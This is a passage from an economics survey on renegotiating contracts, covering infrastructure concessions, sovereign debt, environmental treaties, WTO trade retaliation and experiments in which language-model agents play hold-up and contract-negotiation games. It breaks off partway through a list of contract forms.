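Guasch found some evidence of this kind of bidding. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of concessions awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those that a government negotiated directly with one firm. In one Latin American country, the winning bidder for a water concession offered to pay the government several times as much as the next bidder. The rules allowed the government to reject the offer as unrealistic, but rejecting the highest bid could have looked corrupt. Soon after winning, the firm asked to renegotiate, and eventually abandoned the concession.

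Renegotiation was also more common when the contract went to the firm that promised users the lowest price (60% of the time) than when it went to the firm that paid the government most (11%). A firm that has paid a large sum in advance loses it by walking away, so its threat to leave is less credible than that of a firm that has paid nothing up front and only promised a low price.

A water company that expects to gain from later changes to its contract bids less than it intends to charge, but expected renegotiation can also raise bids. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway paving, where plans often change after the contract is awarded. They estimated that adapting to these changes costs 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, beyond the ordinary cost of the work. Builders include these costs of disruption and renegotiation in their bids, so taxpayers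 pay more when builders expect changes.

Some contracts can adjust without renegotiation. Guasch describes an auction that Eduardo Engel, Ronald Fischer and Alexander Galetovic designed for toll roads. Each firm names the total revenue it wants, in present value, and the lowest bidder keeps the road until it has collected that much. Ignoring discounting, a firm that asks for 100 million keeps the road for 10 years if tolls bring in 10 million a year, and for 20 years if they bring in 5 million. The firm can't use low traffic as a reason to ask for higher tolls. The method suits roads and bridges, where the quality of service has little effect on demand, but lenders may dislike not knowing how long the concession will last.

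Guasch also advises governments to hold firms to their bids and let some concessions fail. According to figures he cites, only 48 of 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide were cancelled between 1990 and 2001. He suspects that this was too few for governments to gain a reputation for refusing to renegotiate. Each refusal is hard on the government that makes it, while later governments get much of the benefit, which may explain why refusals are rare.

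### Adjustment or opportunism

Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002), in an earlier version of their 2008 article, distinguish two reasons for renegotiating. The contract may have left something out, so that both sides can gain by changing it, or weak enforcement may allow one side to take money from the other. Most of the loan renegotiations look like the first kind and many of the concession renegotiations like the second, but it is hard to tell from the contracts alone.

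Suppose a water company wins a concession auction by bidding a price of 10, and two years later gets the price raised to 13. If its costs have risen from 10 to 13, the change lets it keep supplying water. This can easily happen after a currency collapse, such as Mexico's in 1994, because the firm collects local money but often owes dollars. If its costs were 13 all along, it won the auction with a bid it never meant to honour. The amended contract is the same in both cases, and the firm would give the same reason for the change, since most concessions entitle it to a fair return and the government can't easily check its costs.

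The fact that both sides agreed to a change does not show that it created value. As Roberts and Sufi point out, the parties will agree to a change only if each prefers it to the alternatives available at the time. The Alaskan cannery's superintendent also preferred new wages to an idle season. Even a lower interest rate for a successful borrower may only move money from the bank to the company.

Opportunism is a plausible explanation for the renegotiation of many concessions, given its timing and the effect of the award method. Two years is a short time for a 20-year contract to go out of date, though the loans also changed early. But a low rate of renegotiation doesn't show that a contract is good. Guasch thinks firms that negotiated directly with a government seldom asked for changes because they had already obtained generous terms.

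Comparing different kinds of contract doesn't solve the problem, because the parties choose the terms with later changes in mind. If governments cap prices mainly where they expect costs to be uncertain, capped contracts will be renegotiated more often even if the caps have no effect. Guasch and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by predicting each contract's terms from those common in other countries at the time. This works only if the terms common abroad affect renegotiation solely through the contract's own terms. A worldwide recession, for example, could violate this condition by influencing both the terms used abroad and how often contracts are renegotiated.

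The records also omit contracts that nobody signed. Suppose a water system costs 100 to build and would earn 14 a year, and investors need a return of 12%. They would bid if they trusted the government to keep its promises, but not if they needed another 5 percentage points to cover the risk that a later mayor will cut the price. Guasch, Laffont and Straub cite estimates that such risks add 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital. An extra 5 points would reduce what a firm will pay for a concession by about 35%, or require prices about 20% higher. These estimates indicate how much renegotiation may cost users of existing services, but not how many services were never built.

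A government that nobody trusts could therefore have no renegotiations because it has no contracts. Some loans may also exist only because the borrower expects to renegotiate, and these would disappear if the law forbade changes. To compare the investment that a ban on renegotiation would protect with the flexibility it would remove, one must know how many contracts go unsigned for lack of trust and how many are signed only because they can be changed. Neither number can be determined from signed contracts alone.

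## Field evidence: sovereign debt

When a company breaks a loan agreement, its bank can seize its assets through the courts. A government that stops paying foreign lenders keeps nearly everything it owns, because most of it lies within its own borders. Governments can usually afford to repay. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) pointed out that Chile was the only major Latin American debtor of the 1980s that owed as much as one year's national income. Even though lenders can seize so little, governments repay often enough that foreigners have been lending to them for two centuries. Economists disagree about why governments repay.

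### The threat of no more loans

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argued in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that a government repays so that it can borrow again. Suppose a country lives on imports, and its export earnings alternate between 36 in good periods and nothing in bad ones. Spending c is worth √c to the country, and its discount factor δ is 0.8. In each bad period it borrows 16 at 25% interest, the rate at which equally patient lenders break even. It repays 20 in the next good period, so it always has 16 to spend.

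If the country keeps the 20, it can spend 36 now, which raises its payoff from 4 to 6. But if nobody lends to it again, it will have nothing to spend in the next bad period, which lowers its payoff by 4, or 3.2 after discounting. The same comparison applies to every later pair of periods, so the country repays.

If the borrower earned 16 in bad periods instead of nothing, losing access to loans would hurt much less, and no loan of this kind, however small, would be worth repaying. Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that lenders set a ceiling on each country's debt. When income is predictable, the ceiling is higher for countries whose income varies more. Charging a past defaulter a higher interest rate is no substitute for refusing to lend, because a government that doesn't intend to repay doesn't care about the rate.

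Permanent exclusion has the same weakness as grim trigger. In the next bad period, the country would borrow at slightly more than 25%, and a lender who expected the old arrangement to resume would gain by agreeing. A competing lender may agree even if the one the country cheated refuses.

### Debt as a permanent negotiation

Bulow and Rogoff assume that lenders and governments will renegotiate whenever both can gain. The amount a government pays then depends on what each side can do if they fail to agree. Lenders can ask courts in their own countries to seize the debtor's shipments and bank balances, and banks can withhold the short-term credit that most trade relies on.

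Suppose a country's exports sell for 100 a year abroad but would be worth only 60 at home, and sanctions would cost it 30. If the goods spoil quickly, delay hurts both sides about equally, so pure bargaining would split the 100 evenly. The country pays the smallest of three amounts:

- 50, its share of the bill under pure bargaining.
- 40, its gain from trade, because it would rather keep its goods at home than pay more.
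- 30, the cost of sanctions, because it would rather trade under sanctions than pay more.

The country therefore pays 30 a year. At 5% interest these payments are worth 600, so lenders won't lend more than that, whatever repayment the contract specifies. If sanctions cost the country 45, it would pay 40, and even harsher sanctions wouldn't get the lenders any more.

The two sides always reach a deal in this model, so lenders never impose the sanctions. The threat is still credible because lenders keep part of what they seize, so they have no reason to hold back if the country ships goods without an agreement.

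The model also implies that modest debt relief may achieve little. If this country owes 1,000, forgiving 200 changes nothing, because it still pays 30 a year. Bulow and Rogoff add that lenders may set the face value too high so that they can collect more in good years and settle for less in bad ones. Partial default then adjusts payments to events that a court couldn't verify.

The evidence on sanctions is mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite Peruvian officials who estimated that evading sanctions after a total default would cost 10% to 15% of the value of the country's trade. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, cite historical work by Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes, who found lenders and their governments markedly reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade. That reluctance makes the threat of sanctions less credible, though it doesn't refute the theory.

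### Saving instead of borrowing

In a separate paper, *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) proved that the fear of losing future loans can't sustain lending without sanctions if a defaulter can still save and buy insurance abroad. This holds even if lenders never forgive a default, so it is a different objection from the one about renegotiation.

The country in the earlier example, which repays 20 in every good period, could stop paying and deposit 12.8 in a foreign bank instead. At 25% interest the deposit grows to 16, the amount the country used to borrow. If it does this in every good period, it can still spend 16 in bad periods without a lender, and its spending in good periods rises to 23.2.

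When income is unpredictable, a bad period may come before the country has saved enough. The general proof therefore uses insurance that the country pays for in advance:

1. Define the country's debt as the expected present value of its future repayments. These can't exceed the value of all its future income, so the debt never exceeds some fraction k of that value. Let k be the smallest fraction for which this is true.
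2. Suppose k is above zero. At some point the debt must come close to the limit, and the country then stops paying its lenders.
3. It uses part of the money to buy insurance. In the next period, the insurance pays the difference between the limit and what the debt would have been under the old arrangement. The debt never exceeds the limit, so this difference is never negative and the country never owes the insurer anything. The insurer breaks even on average, so it is willing to sell.
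4. The country repeats this in every period. After the first, its premiums minus payouts are lower than the old repayments by a fraction k of its income. It also pays less in the first period, so it always has more to spend than if it had kept repaying.
5. The country would therefore default. Lenders foresee this, so k must be zero and nobody lends.

Bulow and Rogoff allow that a default could damage a country's standing in other ways, for example by setting off a trade war. The severity of that damage would limit how much the country could borrow. But they think loans to developing countries depend mainly on lenders' legal rights, including the right to seize a defaulter's deposits.

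### Punishing a default without wasting the gains

The proof assumes that foreign banks and insurers keep their promises because courts in their own countries make them. Kletzer and Wright drop this assumption. In their model nothing can compel a borrower or a lender to pay, and the two sides can renegotiate any punishment.

A borrower that misses a payment gets nothing from the lender until it makes a payment large enough to give the lender the entire gain from resuming the relationship. In the example, a country that defaults in a good period gets no loan in the next bad period and pays 24.9 instead of 20 in the good period after that. From then on, it receives 11.1 in bad periods and pays 24.9 in good ones, which leaves it 11.1 to spend in every period.

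This leaves the country as badly off as permanent exclusion would. But once it pays, its spending is smooth again, and the lender earns more than before the default. The lender therefore does not want to forgive, as with penance in the prisoner's dilemma, so the punishment is weakly renegotiation-proof. It also passes the stricter tests, because no other self-enforcing agreement would be better for both sides. A lender that withholds a promised loan faces a similar punishment.

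While the first lender is refusing to lend, the country can't borrow from a second one, because the second lender expects not to be repaid. Suppose the second lender did lend it 16. When that loan fell due, the first lender could offer to resume the old relationship for less than the country owed the second. The country would accept and default on the second lender. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating the cheater. The country can't save with the second lender either, because that lender would keep the deposit.

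Courts make banks honour deposits, which supports Bulow and Rogoff's assumption. But Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, note that the same courts can let unpaid creditors seize a defaulter's foreign assets. Banks impounded Iranian balances in this way in 1979. A defaulting government therefore can't count on saving abroad, so the threat of losing access to loans again does something to deter default, though only with the help of the courts.

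Kletzer and Wright's mechanism works without courts, but only for borrowers who are patient and risk-averse enough. They calculate that a country whose output varies as much as Latin America's did in the 1980s needs an annual discount factor above 0.92 if it is very risk-averse, and above about 0.955 if it is somewhat less so.

### What creditors lose

A haircut is the share of a debt's value that creditors lose in a restructuring. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2011) measures it by comparing the present values of the old and new debts at the same interest rate. For example, if a government replaces a promise of 100 next year with a promise of 100 in five years, the haircut at a 10% rate is about 32%, even though the face value hasn't changed.

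Cruces and Trebesch collected all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010. The average haircut was 37%, and half were between 23% and 53%. In *Sovereign Haircuts* (2024), Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues extended the record to 327 restructurings since 1815 and found an average of around 45%, with little change over two centuries. Creditors lost everything in only about 3% of defaults, usually after wars, revolutions or the break-up of states. In about half the restructurings, the government got more time to pay but no reduction in face value.

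These losses needn't make lending unprofitable, because lenders charge for the risk. Kletzer and Wright cite a study by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton of 1,552 bonds from ten borrowing governments. The bonds promised about 2 percentage points a year more than the lenders' own government bonds, and after defaults they still earned 0.42 points more. American loans to foreign governments in the 1920s earned 4.6% a year, compared with 4.1% on US Treasury bonds, even though nearly half, by value, of a sample of US foreign bonds from that decade went into default. These returns are consistent with lenders expecting partial default in bad times and pricing it in from the start.

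Earlier studies had found that defaulters could often borrow again within two years and paid little extra for it, but those studies recorded only whether a country had defaulted. Cruces and Trebesch also measured the haircut, or how much creditors had lost. They found that a haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with interest rates 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. It was also associated with a 50% lower likelihood of returning to international markets in any given year.

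Markets therefore seem to respond to the size of the loss, which is closer to a graded punishment than permanent exclusion. But the higher interest rate looks too small to deter default by itself. On 100 of restructured debt, the larger haircut costs creditors 22, while the extra interest on 100 of new borrowing starts at 1.5 a year and falls. Reduced access to loans may matter more. The comparison also can't separate punishment from ordinary caution, since a government that imposes a large loss may be a worse risk for other reasons.

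### Why settlements take so long

In Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model, the parties agree at once, but actual negotiations are slow. Aguiar and Amador report that David Benjamin and Mark Wright studied 90 defaults in 73 countries and found that restructuring took eight years on average. Longer negotiations were associated with larger losses for creditors, and the median country finished restructuring with a slightly higher ratio of debt to national income than when it defaulted. Bulow and Rogoff had expected that explaining such delays would require a model with private information.

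Many settlements also fail to last. Graf von Luckner and colleagues find that ending a default takes two restructurings on average and has taken as many as seven. Defaults are now shorter than in the nineteenth century, but interim deals have become more common. These deals typically give creditors smaller haircuts and fail to end the crisis. Belize restructured in 2017, 2020 and 2021, and Mozambique in 2016, 2019 and 2023. This supports Bulow and Rogoff's assumption that both sides treat each agreement as open to further revision.

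Several defaults of the 2020s ended sooner than Benjamin and Wright's average. Zambia missed a bond payment in November 2020 and exchanged its bonds in June 2024. Sri Lanka stopped paying in April 2022 and completed its main bond exchange in December 2024. Ghana stopped paying in December 2022 and completed its exchange in October 2024. Ethiopia missed a payment in December 2023 and still had not completed a deal with its bondholders two years later.

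Zambia could have finished restructuring its debt earlier, but the governments that had lent to it, including China's, objected to its 2023 deal with bondholders because the bondholders weren't giving up enough. These governments were outsiders who stood to lose from the renegotiation, and their objection delayed it but didn't prevent it.

### Choosing how hard renegotiation should be

A single bond can have thousands of holders. Suppose a government in default offers new bonds worth 60 in exchange for old ones with a face value of 100, which would be worth only 40 if the default dragged on. The holders would gain if they all accepted. But someone who owns 1 of the 100 may do better by refusing while the others accept, because the government might later pay that small claim in full to avoid a lawsuit. If too many holders refuse for this reason, the exchange fails.

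A collective action clause lets a stated majority of bondholders, often 75%, change a bond's terms for all of them. A higher required majority makes renegotiation harder. Requiring unanimity makes default more painful for the government, which strengthens its reason to pay, but it can also prolong defaults that happen anyway. Lenders might therefore charge a higher interest rate on a bond with a collective action clause because it is easier to restructure, or a lower rate because the clause could spare them years of waiting.

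Mexico put a collective action clause in a bond it sold in New York in 2003 and paid no noticeable premium. Mexico was fairly creditworthy, so this one bond is weak evidence about riskier borrowers. Benjamin and Wright found that longer negotiations are associated with larger losses for creditors. This suggests that obstacles to renegotiation don't protect creditors much, although the worst crises may simply take the longest to settle.

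Bulow (2002) proposed weakening governments' commitments. An American law of 1976 and a British one of 1978 let foreign governments waive their immunity when they borrow, so that lenders can sue them. Bulow would repeal these provisions for developing countries and leave disputes over a state's debts to its own courts as far as possible. If lending depends on legal rights, as he and Rogoff argued, private lenders would then lend these countries much less.

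Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 83% of the defaults since 1987 with above-median haircuts. They suggest that grants and cheap official loans would serve the poorest countries better than market borrowing, but acknowledge that rich donor countries would then decide how much money was available.

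## Field evidence: treaties between states

No court can force a state to comply with a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it only because it prefers to. If a country breaks an agreement to cut pollution, the others can retaliate by polluting more, but this harms them too, which gives them a reason to forgive. A lender in Kletzer and Wright's model has no such reason, because it profits from punishing a government that defaults.

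### Too many punishers

Barrett applied renegotiation-proofness to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and set out a simple version of the argument in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999). Suppose there are N countries. In each period a country can cut its pollution, which costs it c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. We assume that b is less than c, so no country gains by cutting alone, and that bN is greater than c, so each country gains bN − c if all of them cut.

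The obvious punishment is penance, as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The offender cuts its pollution for one period while all the others stop cutting theirs. Each punisher then gets b instead of bN − c, so punishing is at least as good as forgiving only if N ≤ 1 + c/b. With b = 1 and c = 3, the limit is four countries. Each of the four gets 1 if all cut, and a punisher also gets 1 during the penance. With five countries, each punisher would get 2 by forgiving and only 1 by punishing.

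Each new member of the treaty makes punishment more harmful to the punishers, because they suffer from one another's pollution. A punisher saves 3 by not cutting its emissions, but loses 1 for every country that stops cutting, itself included.

The same condition implies that each country's gain from full cooperation, bN − c, can't exceed b, the benefit each country gets from a single country's cut. For 200 countries to cooperate fully when b = 1, cutting must cost each at least 199, so each gains at most 1. If cutting cost only 3, each could gain 197, but the threat that sustains the agreement would not be credible. Barrett concluded that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

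Barrett's 1998 draft, *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives the same limit by assuming that countries always keep the treaties they sign but are free not to sign. With ten countries and the same numbers, four sign and get 1 each, while the other six get 4 each without cutting anything. A fifth member would get only 2, so no other country joins. If one of the four left, the remaining three would no longer gain by cutting, so all four stay. Barrett inferred that the main difficulty is getting countries to take part. A treaty that can deter a member from leaving can also deter it from cheating, since a member that cheats does no more harm than one that leaves.

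Oddly, the model implies that more countries can cooperate when cooperating costs each of them more. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested this on 40 students in Oslo. In each round, a student could keep a sum of money or give it up to raise every group member's payoff by 3. In groups of five, the theory predicted three contributors when giving cost 6 and five when it cost 12. Instead, the share who gave fell from 42.7% at the lower cost to 17.1% at the higher one. It fell just as clearly after the experimenters had explained the theory's solution and picked out who should contribute. The students couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't openly renegotiate. The result counts against the model as a description of how people behave, but it is weaker evidence about governments whose diplomats meet every year.

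Barrett's pessimism also depends on countries having to choose between a full cut and none. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, describe a later model of his that allows smaller cuts. With b = 1 and c = 3, their formula implies that 100 patient countries can sustain a treaty in which each makes about a third of the full cut and gains 33. Each would gain 97 if all made full cuts, but the treaty with smaller cuts is still much better than one among four countries.

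### Letting only a few countries punish

In 2008, Camilla Froyn and Jon Hovi proposed that only m countries should punish an offender while the rest go on cutting. Fujita and Takashima set out the conditions, which are simple when a cut is worth the same to every country:

- A punisher saves c and loses b for each of the m countries that stop. It is willing to punish if m ≤ c/b.
- An offender gains c − b by not cutting and loses bm one period later. With a discount factor of δ, the punishment deters it if m ≥ (c − b)/(δb). The same condition makes it willing to do its penance.

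Neither condition depends on the number of countries in the treaty. With b = 1, c = 3 and δ = 0.9, m must be at least 2.2 and at most 3, so three punishers are enough for any treaty with four or more members. In a treaty with 100 members, a country that cheats gets 99 instead of 97 in the first period and 94 instead of 97 in the next. The three punishers get 97 whether they punish or forgive, so they have no reason to forgive.

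Since m has to be a whole number, the two conditions can conflict. If cutting cost 2.9, two punishers would be too few at δ = 0.9 and three would be too many. Two would be enough if δ were at least 0.95, and some number always works if the countries are patient enough. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) proves a similar result for countries that can choose any level of emissions. If they are patient enough, they can always sustain an efficient treaty that includes every country.

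Barrett had already considered limited punishment in an appendix to his 1998 draft, but rejected it because he thought a punishment credible only if every country except the offender preferred it to forgiveness. In the treaty with 100 members, the 96 countries that neither cheat nor punish each lose 3 while the punishment lasts, so they would all rather forgive. Weak renegotiation-proofness requires only that at least one country prefer the punishment or be indifferent, and the three punishers meet this condition.

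Froyn and Hovi's position seems reasonable if the punishers alone decide whether to resume their cuts. But the 96 bystanders lose a total of 288, and the punishers, who are indifferent, would accept a very small payment to resume. Barrett showed that if countries can make such payments, the old limit of 1 + c/b applies again. Each bystander might leave it to the others to pay, but countries that had managed to negotiate a treaty could presumably raise such a small sum.

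The treaty must also specify who punishes. A punisher gets 97 and a bystander gets 94, so every member would like to be chosen. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* proposes dividing the members into small groups and having each group punish its own offenders. The proposal builds on *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006), which compared one global treaty with two regional ones. With b = 1 and c = 3, each regional treaty can sustain four members, so two treaties have eight members in total, compared with four under a single treaty.

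These models mostly assume that countries are identical. Three small countries could do very little to deter the United States or China by polluting more, so an actual treaty would need punishers large enough for their extra pollution to matter to the offender.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined. The treaty restricts members' trade with countries that stay out, both in these chemicals and in some products that contain them. It doesn't rely on members threatening to damage the ozone layer themselves. The trade restrictions hurt the outsider more than the members, whose producers may even gain.

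Barrett credits the trade restrictions with deterring countries from staying out. But he also argues that the ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. On that view, the treaty added little for those countries and served mainly to bring in poorer countries, which receive money from a special fund to cover their costs, and to stop production from moving to non-members. The near-universal membership is therefore consistent with both Barrett's pessimistic result and his account of how trade measures can overcome it.

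In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and made aid available, but didn't resume production themselves. Russia closed its plants in 2000. The members thus revised the deadline without giving up the goal, though aid is more likely to work on an offender that lacks money than on one that doesn't want to comply.

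### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for about 40 developed countries. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. This resembles penance, but the protocol did not require other countries to do anything if the offender refused. The offender could also negotiate an easier target for the next period or leave the protocol.

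In December 2011, with its emissions far above its Kyoto Protocol target, Canada announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Canada's environment minister said that complying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Other governments criticised the decision but didn't retaliate, and no country ever made extra cuts under the treaty's penalty rule.

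The penalty would also have come late. Fujita and Takashima note that nobody could establish a violation until two or three years after the five-year period ended. A country that polluted too much in 2008 could therefore expect no consequences before about 2015. In the example with three punishers, a penalty delayed by seven years deters cheating only if the interest rate is below about 6% a year.

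Kyoto also had no way to deter countries from staying out, as Barrett noted in 1998. The United States rejected it in 2001. The amendment that set targets for 2013 to 2020 took so long to attract enough ratifications that it entered into force on the last day of that period.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Harstad (2020) observes that the bargaining procedure changed between Kyoto and Paris while the commitment period stayed at five years. Countries make new pledges every five years, so revision is planned. A committee reviews compliance but can't impose penalties. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, when 194 members remained, including the European Union.

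No country followed the United States when it first left the Paris Agreement. If the agreement had depended on a threat to stop cutting emissions when a large member left, that departure should have set off others. Most members may have pledged only what they meant to do anyway, or they may have cut emissions for reasons outside the model, such as cheaper solar power or pressure from voters. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of members, because both predict wide membership.

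A good record of compliance is just as ambiguous. In a dispute Barrett describes, Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states generally keep their treaties without needing sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states keep them because they avoid signing treaties that require much of them. Deciding between these views would require knowing what states would have done without the treaty.

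Comparing Montreal with Kyoto doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Only Montreal had trade restrictions, but replacing a few chemicals was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, and far fewer companies made those chemicals. Montreal does show that a treaty can attract every country and still change what they produce. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto shows that a penalty does little if the offender can avoid it by leaving. Neither case shows how often a credible penalty would have saved a treaty that failed.

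### Trade retaliation as planned renegotiation

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep their tariffs within agreed limits, but the rules allow changes to those limits. A member that wants to raise a tariff above its limit first negotiates with the countries most affected, usually offering lower tariffs on other goods as compensation. If they can't agree, the member may raise the tariff anyway, and those countries may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. As in the contracts that Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey designed, the rules fix the default outcome and leave the parties to bargain from there.

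A member that breaks a rule faces a similar choice. If it loses a case and doesn't comply within a reasonable time, it can offer compensation. Otherwise the country that complained may ask for permission to retaliate, up to the value of the trade it has lost. This settles who punishes, which Froyn and Hovi's proposal leaves open. Retaliatory tariffs still raise prices for the punisher's own consumers, but they also protect its producers. Its government may care more about the producers, which can give it a reason to retaliate that the countries in Barrett's model lack.

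Sometimes the offender keeps its policy and compensates the other side. The European Union refused to lift its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999. In a 2009 deal, the EU kept the ban but agreed to import more hormone-free beef, and the United States eventually dropped its tariffs. After Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies, the United States began paying $147.3 million a year in 2010 to support Brazilian cotton farming, and in 2014 it settled the dispute for another $300 million.

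These threats were credible enough to extract compensation, but they didn't make the offender obey the original rule. The limit on retaliation makes this outcome likely, because a country that gains more from breaking a rule than its partner loses can compensate the partner and still gain. Both governments may then be better off than under strict compliance.

The WTO's dispute settlement system works less well when the offender is powerful or can delay. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A country that lost a case could then stall it by appealing, because the Appellate Body could not hear the appeal. When the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, China retaliated, but the European Union suspended its planned countermeasures and negotiated.

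The bargain can also leave out other countries the offender has harmed. Benin and Chad joined Brazil's cotton case as third parties because American subsidies lowered the price their farmers received. The settlement was between Brazil and the United States alone, though it allowed some of the money to be spent on cotton projects in sub-Saharan Africa.

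## Experiments with AI agents that make and revise contracts

Experimenters can have AI agents play the same deal hundreds of times under different rules and ask both sides for their forecasts. Nobody can rerun a real agreement like the Kyoto Protocol with a harsher penalty rule, or go back and ask each government what it expected the others to do. The agents in these studies are language models, which read the rules of a game as text and write back their moves.

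### An option that the buyer can reopen

Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the hold-up game in which a seller can spend $8,000 to raise a good's value to one buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The agents represented invented companies in 32 lines of business. In one version, the seller could adapt a water treatment unit to fit an aquarium's tanks. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own company's profit and told that the two companies would never meet again. Opus sold to Sol in a third of the 1,440 games, Sol sold to Opus in another third, and Sol played both sides in the rest.

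| Arrangement | Games in which the seller adapted the good |
|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price | 0 of 288 |
| No contract, but the rules mention 15 as a common price | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 0 of 288 (every buyer refused to sign) |
| Buyer's option at 15, with no later sale | 288 of 288 |
| Buyer's option at 15, or the buyer names a new price | 0 of 288 |

When the option could be renegotiated, every buyer let it lapse and named a new price. All but two of these prices were 0 or 1, and the sellers accepted them. One seller explained its choice in advance: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

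This is what backward induction predicts. The theorems also assume that the parties foresee renegotiation, and these agents did. Before play began, buyers estimated the chance that the seller would adapt at 99% on average under the option with no later sale, and at 5% or less under every other arrangement.

No seller adapted the good when the buyer could name a price, so the games don't show how buyers would have responded if one had. Yao and colleagues therefore asked buyer agents directly. Even when they learned that the seller had adapted the good, none exercised the renegotiable option and none offered more than 1. Adapting would have cost the seller 8 and raised its revenue by at most about 0.2 on average, so the sellers were right not to expect buyers to reward it.

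The results are very uniform, but the 288 games are not independent tests, because the same two models answered similar questions throughout. Sol played in every game, and Opus never played against itself.

### Reasoning or recall

Hold-up is a standard textbook topic, so the models may have recalled the answer instead of working it out. The instruction to maximise profit may also have pushed them towards it. Yao and colleagues ran a further 576 games without that instruction and without asking sellers to forecast their revenue, since the question could have prompted them to do the sums. Sellers still adapted in every game with the non-renegotiable option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. The prompt still introduced each agent as a company's sales or procurement agent, so we don't know how the models would bargain for a client who cared about fairness.

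Another study changed the numbers so that the usual advice about options would be wrong. In one game, the option price was 10, and the good was worth 14 to the buyer unadapted and 42 adapted. The buyer would exercise the option either way, so the seller had nothing to gain by adapting, even though it would have added 28 of value and cost less than 10. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted. The option price covered the cost of adapting, so they can't simply have been following the rule "adapt if the option price covers the cost".

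In other games, adapting would have won the sale but cost more than the option price. Only nine of these games reached the seller's decision. Opus was the seller in all nine and never adapted. Sol declined to sign such contracts, which cost it nothing but left its reasoning untested. When the option price was high enough to make adapting worthwhile, all 96 sellers adapted.

This is good evidence that the agents followed the payoffs under the non-renegotiable option. The renegotiable option allows no similar check, because in theory no option price would make investment worthwhile, so the agents' behaviour in those games could reflect either careful reasoning or a memorised answer.

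The last study shows that Opus and Sol sometimes invest even without a contract. They played a buyer who could invest before trading with an automated seller. The seller's program set the price in some games, and the buyer set it in others. In all 768 decisions, the models chose the most profitable investment, which was zero when the program set the price and a positive amount when they set it themselves.

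Two smaller models did worse when they set the price. Out of a possible 137 on average, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 89 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 32, mostly by offering the seller far more than necessary. When the prompt stated which prices the program would accept, their losses fell to 37 and 5. A seller that invests may therefore get some return because a weaker buyer mistakenly offers too much.

### Why people invested and the agents didn't

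Under the renegotiable option, 67.2% of the human pairs in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment invested, but none of the pairs of AI agents did. One possible reason is that a human seller may angrily refuse a low offer. The buyer agents faced no such risk, because the seller agents accepted almost any offer.

Fear of refusal is probably only part of the explanation, though. Exercising the option gives the buyer 7, while an offer of 1 gives her 21 if the seller accepts, so a purely selfish buyer would prefer to offer 1 unless she thought the chance of refusal was more than two-thirds. The contract may also have acted as a reference point, as Hoppe and Schmitz suggest.

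Hoppe and Schmitz had no treatment that mentioned the price of 15 without a contract. Yao and colleagues added one, but neither the number nor the renegotiable contract affected the agents, so the comparison can't show whether the number or the contract influenced people.

Another difference is that Hoppe and Schmitz's participants were playing for their own money and could be generous with it, while each agent represented a company. A human purchasing manager with a profit target might behave more like the agents than like a student in a laboratory. Testing this would require an experiment with people who bargain for an employer, or with agents whose clients want them to be fair.

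### Contracts that a program enforces

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate their own contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, whereas the experimenters wrote the contracts in Yao and colleagues' games. Two players start in one corner of a board of red and blue squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up one chip of its colour. Each player has two green chips for the start and the finish, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. A player that finishes gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

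Each player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves. Without a contract, nothing forces players to keep these promises. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On average, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

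The agents could also negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the first move. Wyse and colleagues compared three forms:

- **Coded trades.** The contract lists who will pay for which squares, and a program moves the chips automatically. A player that can't pay scores 0.
- **Trades in plain language.** The agents keep the text of their negotiation. Before each move, another language model reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that square.
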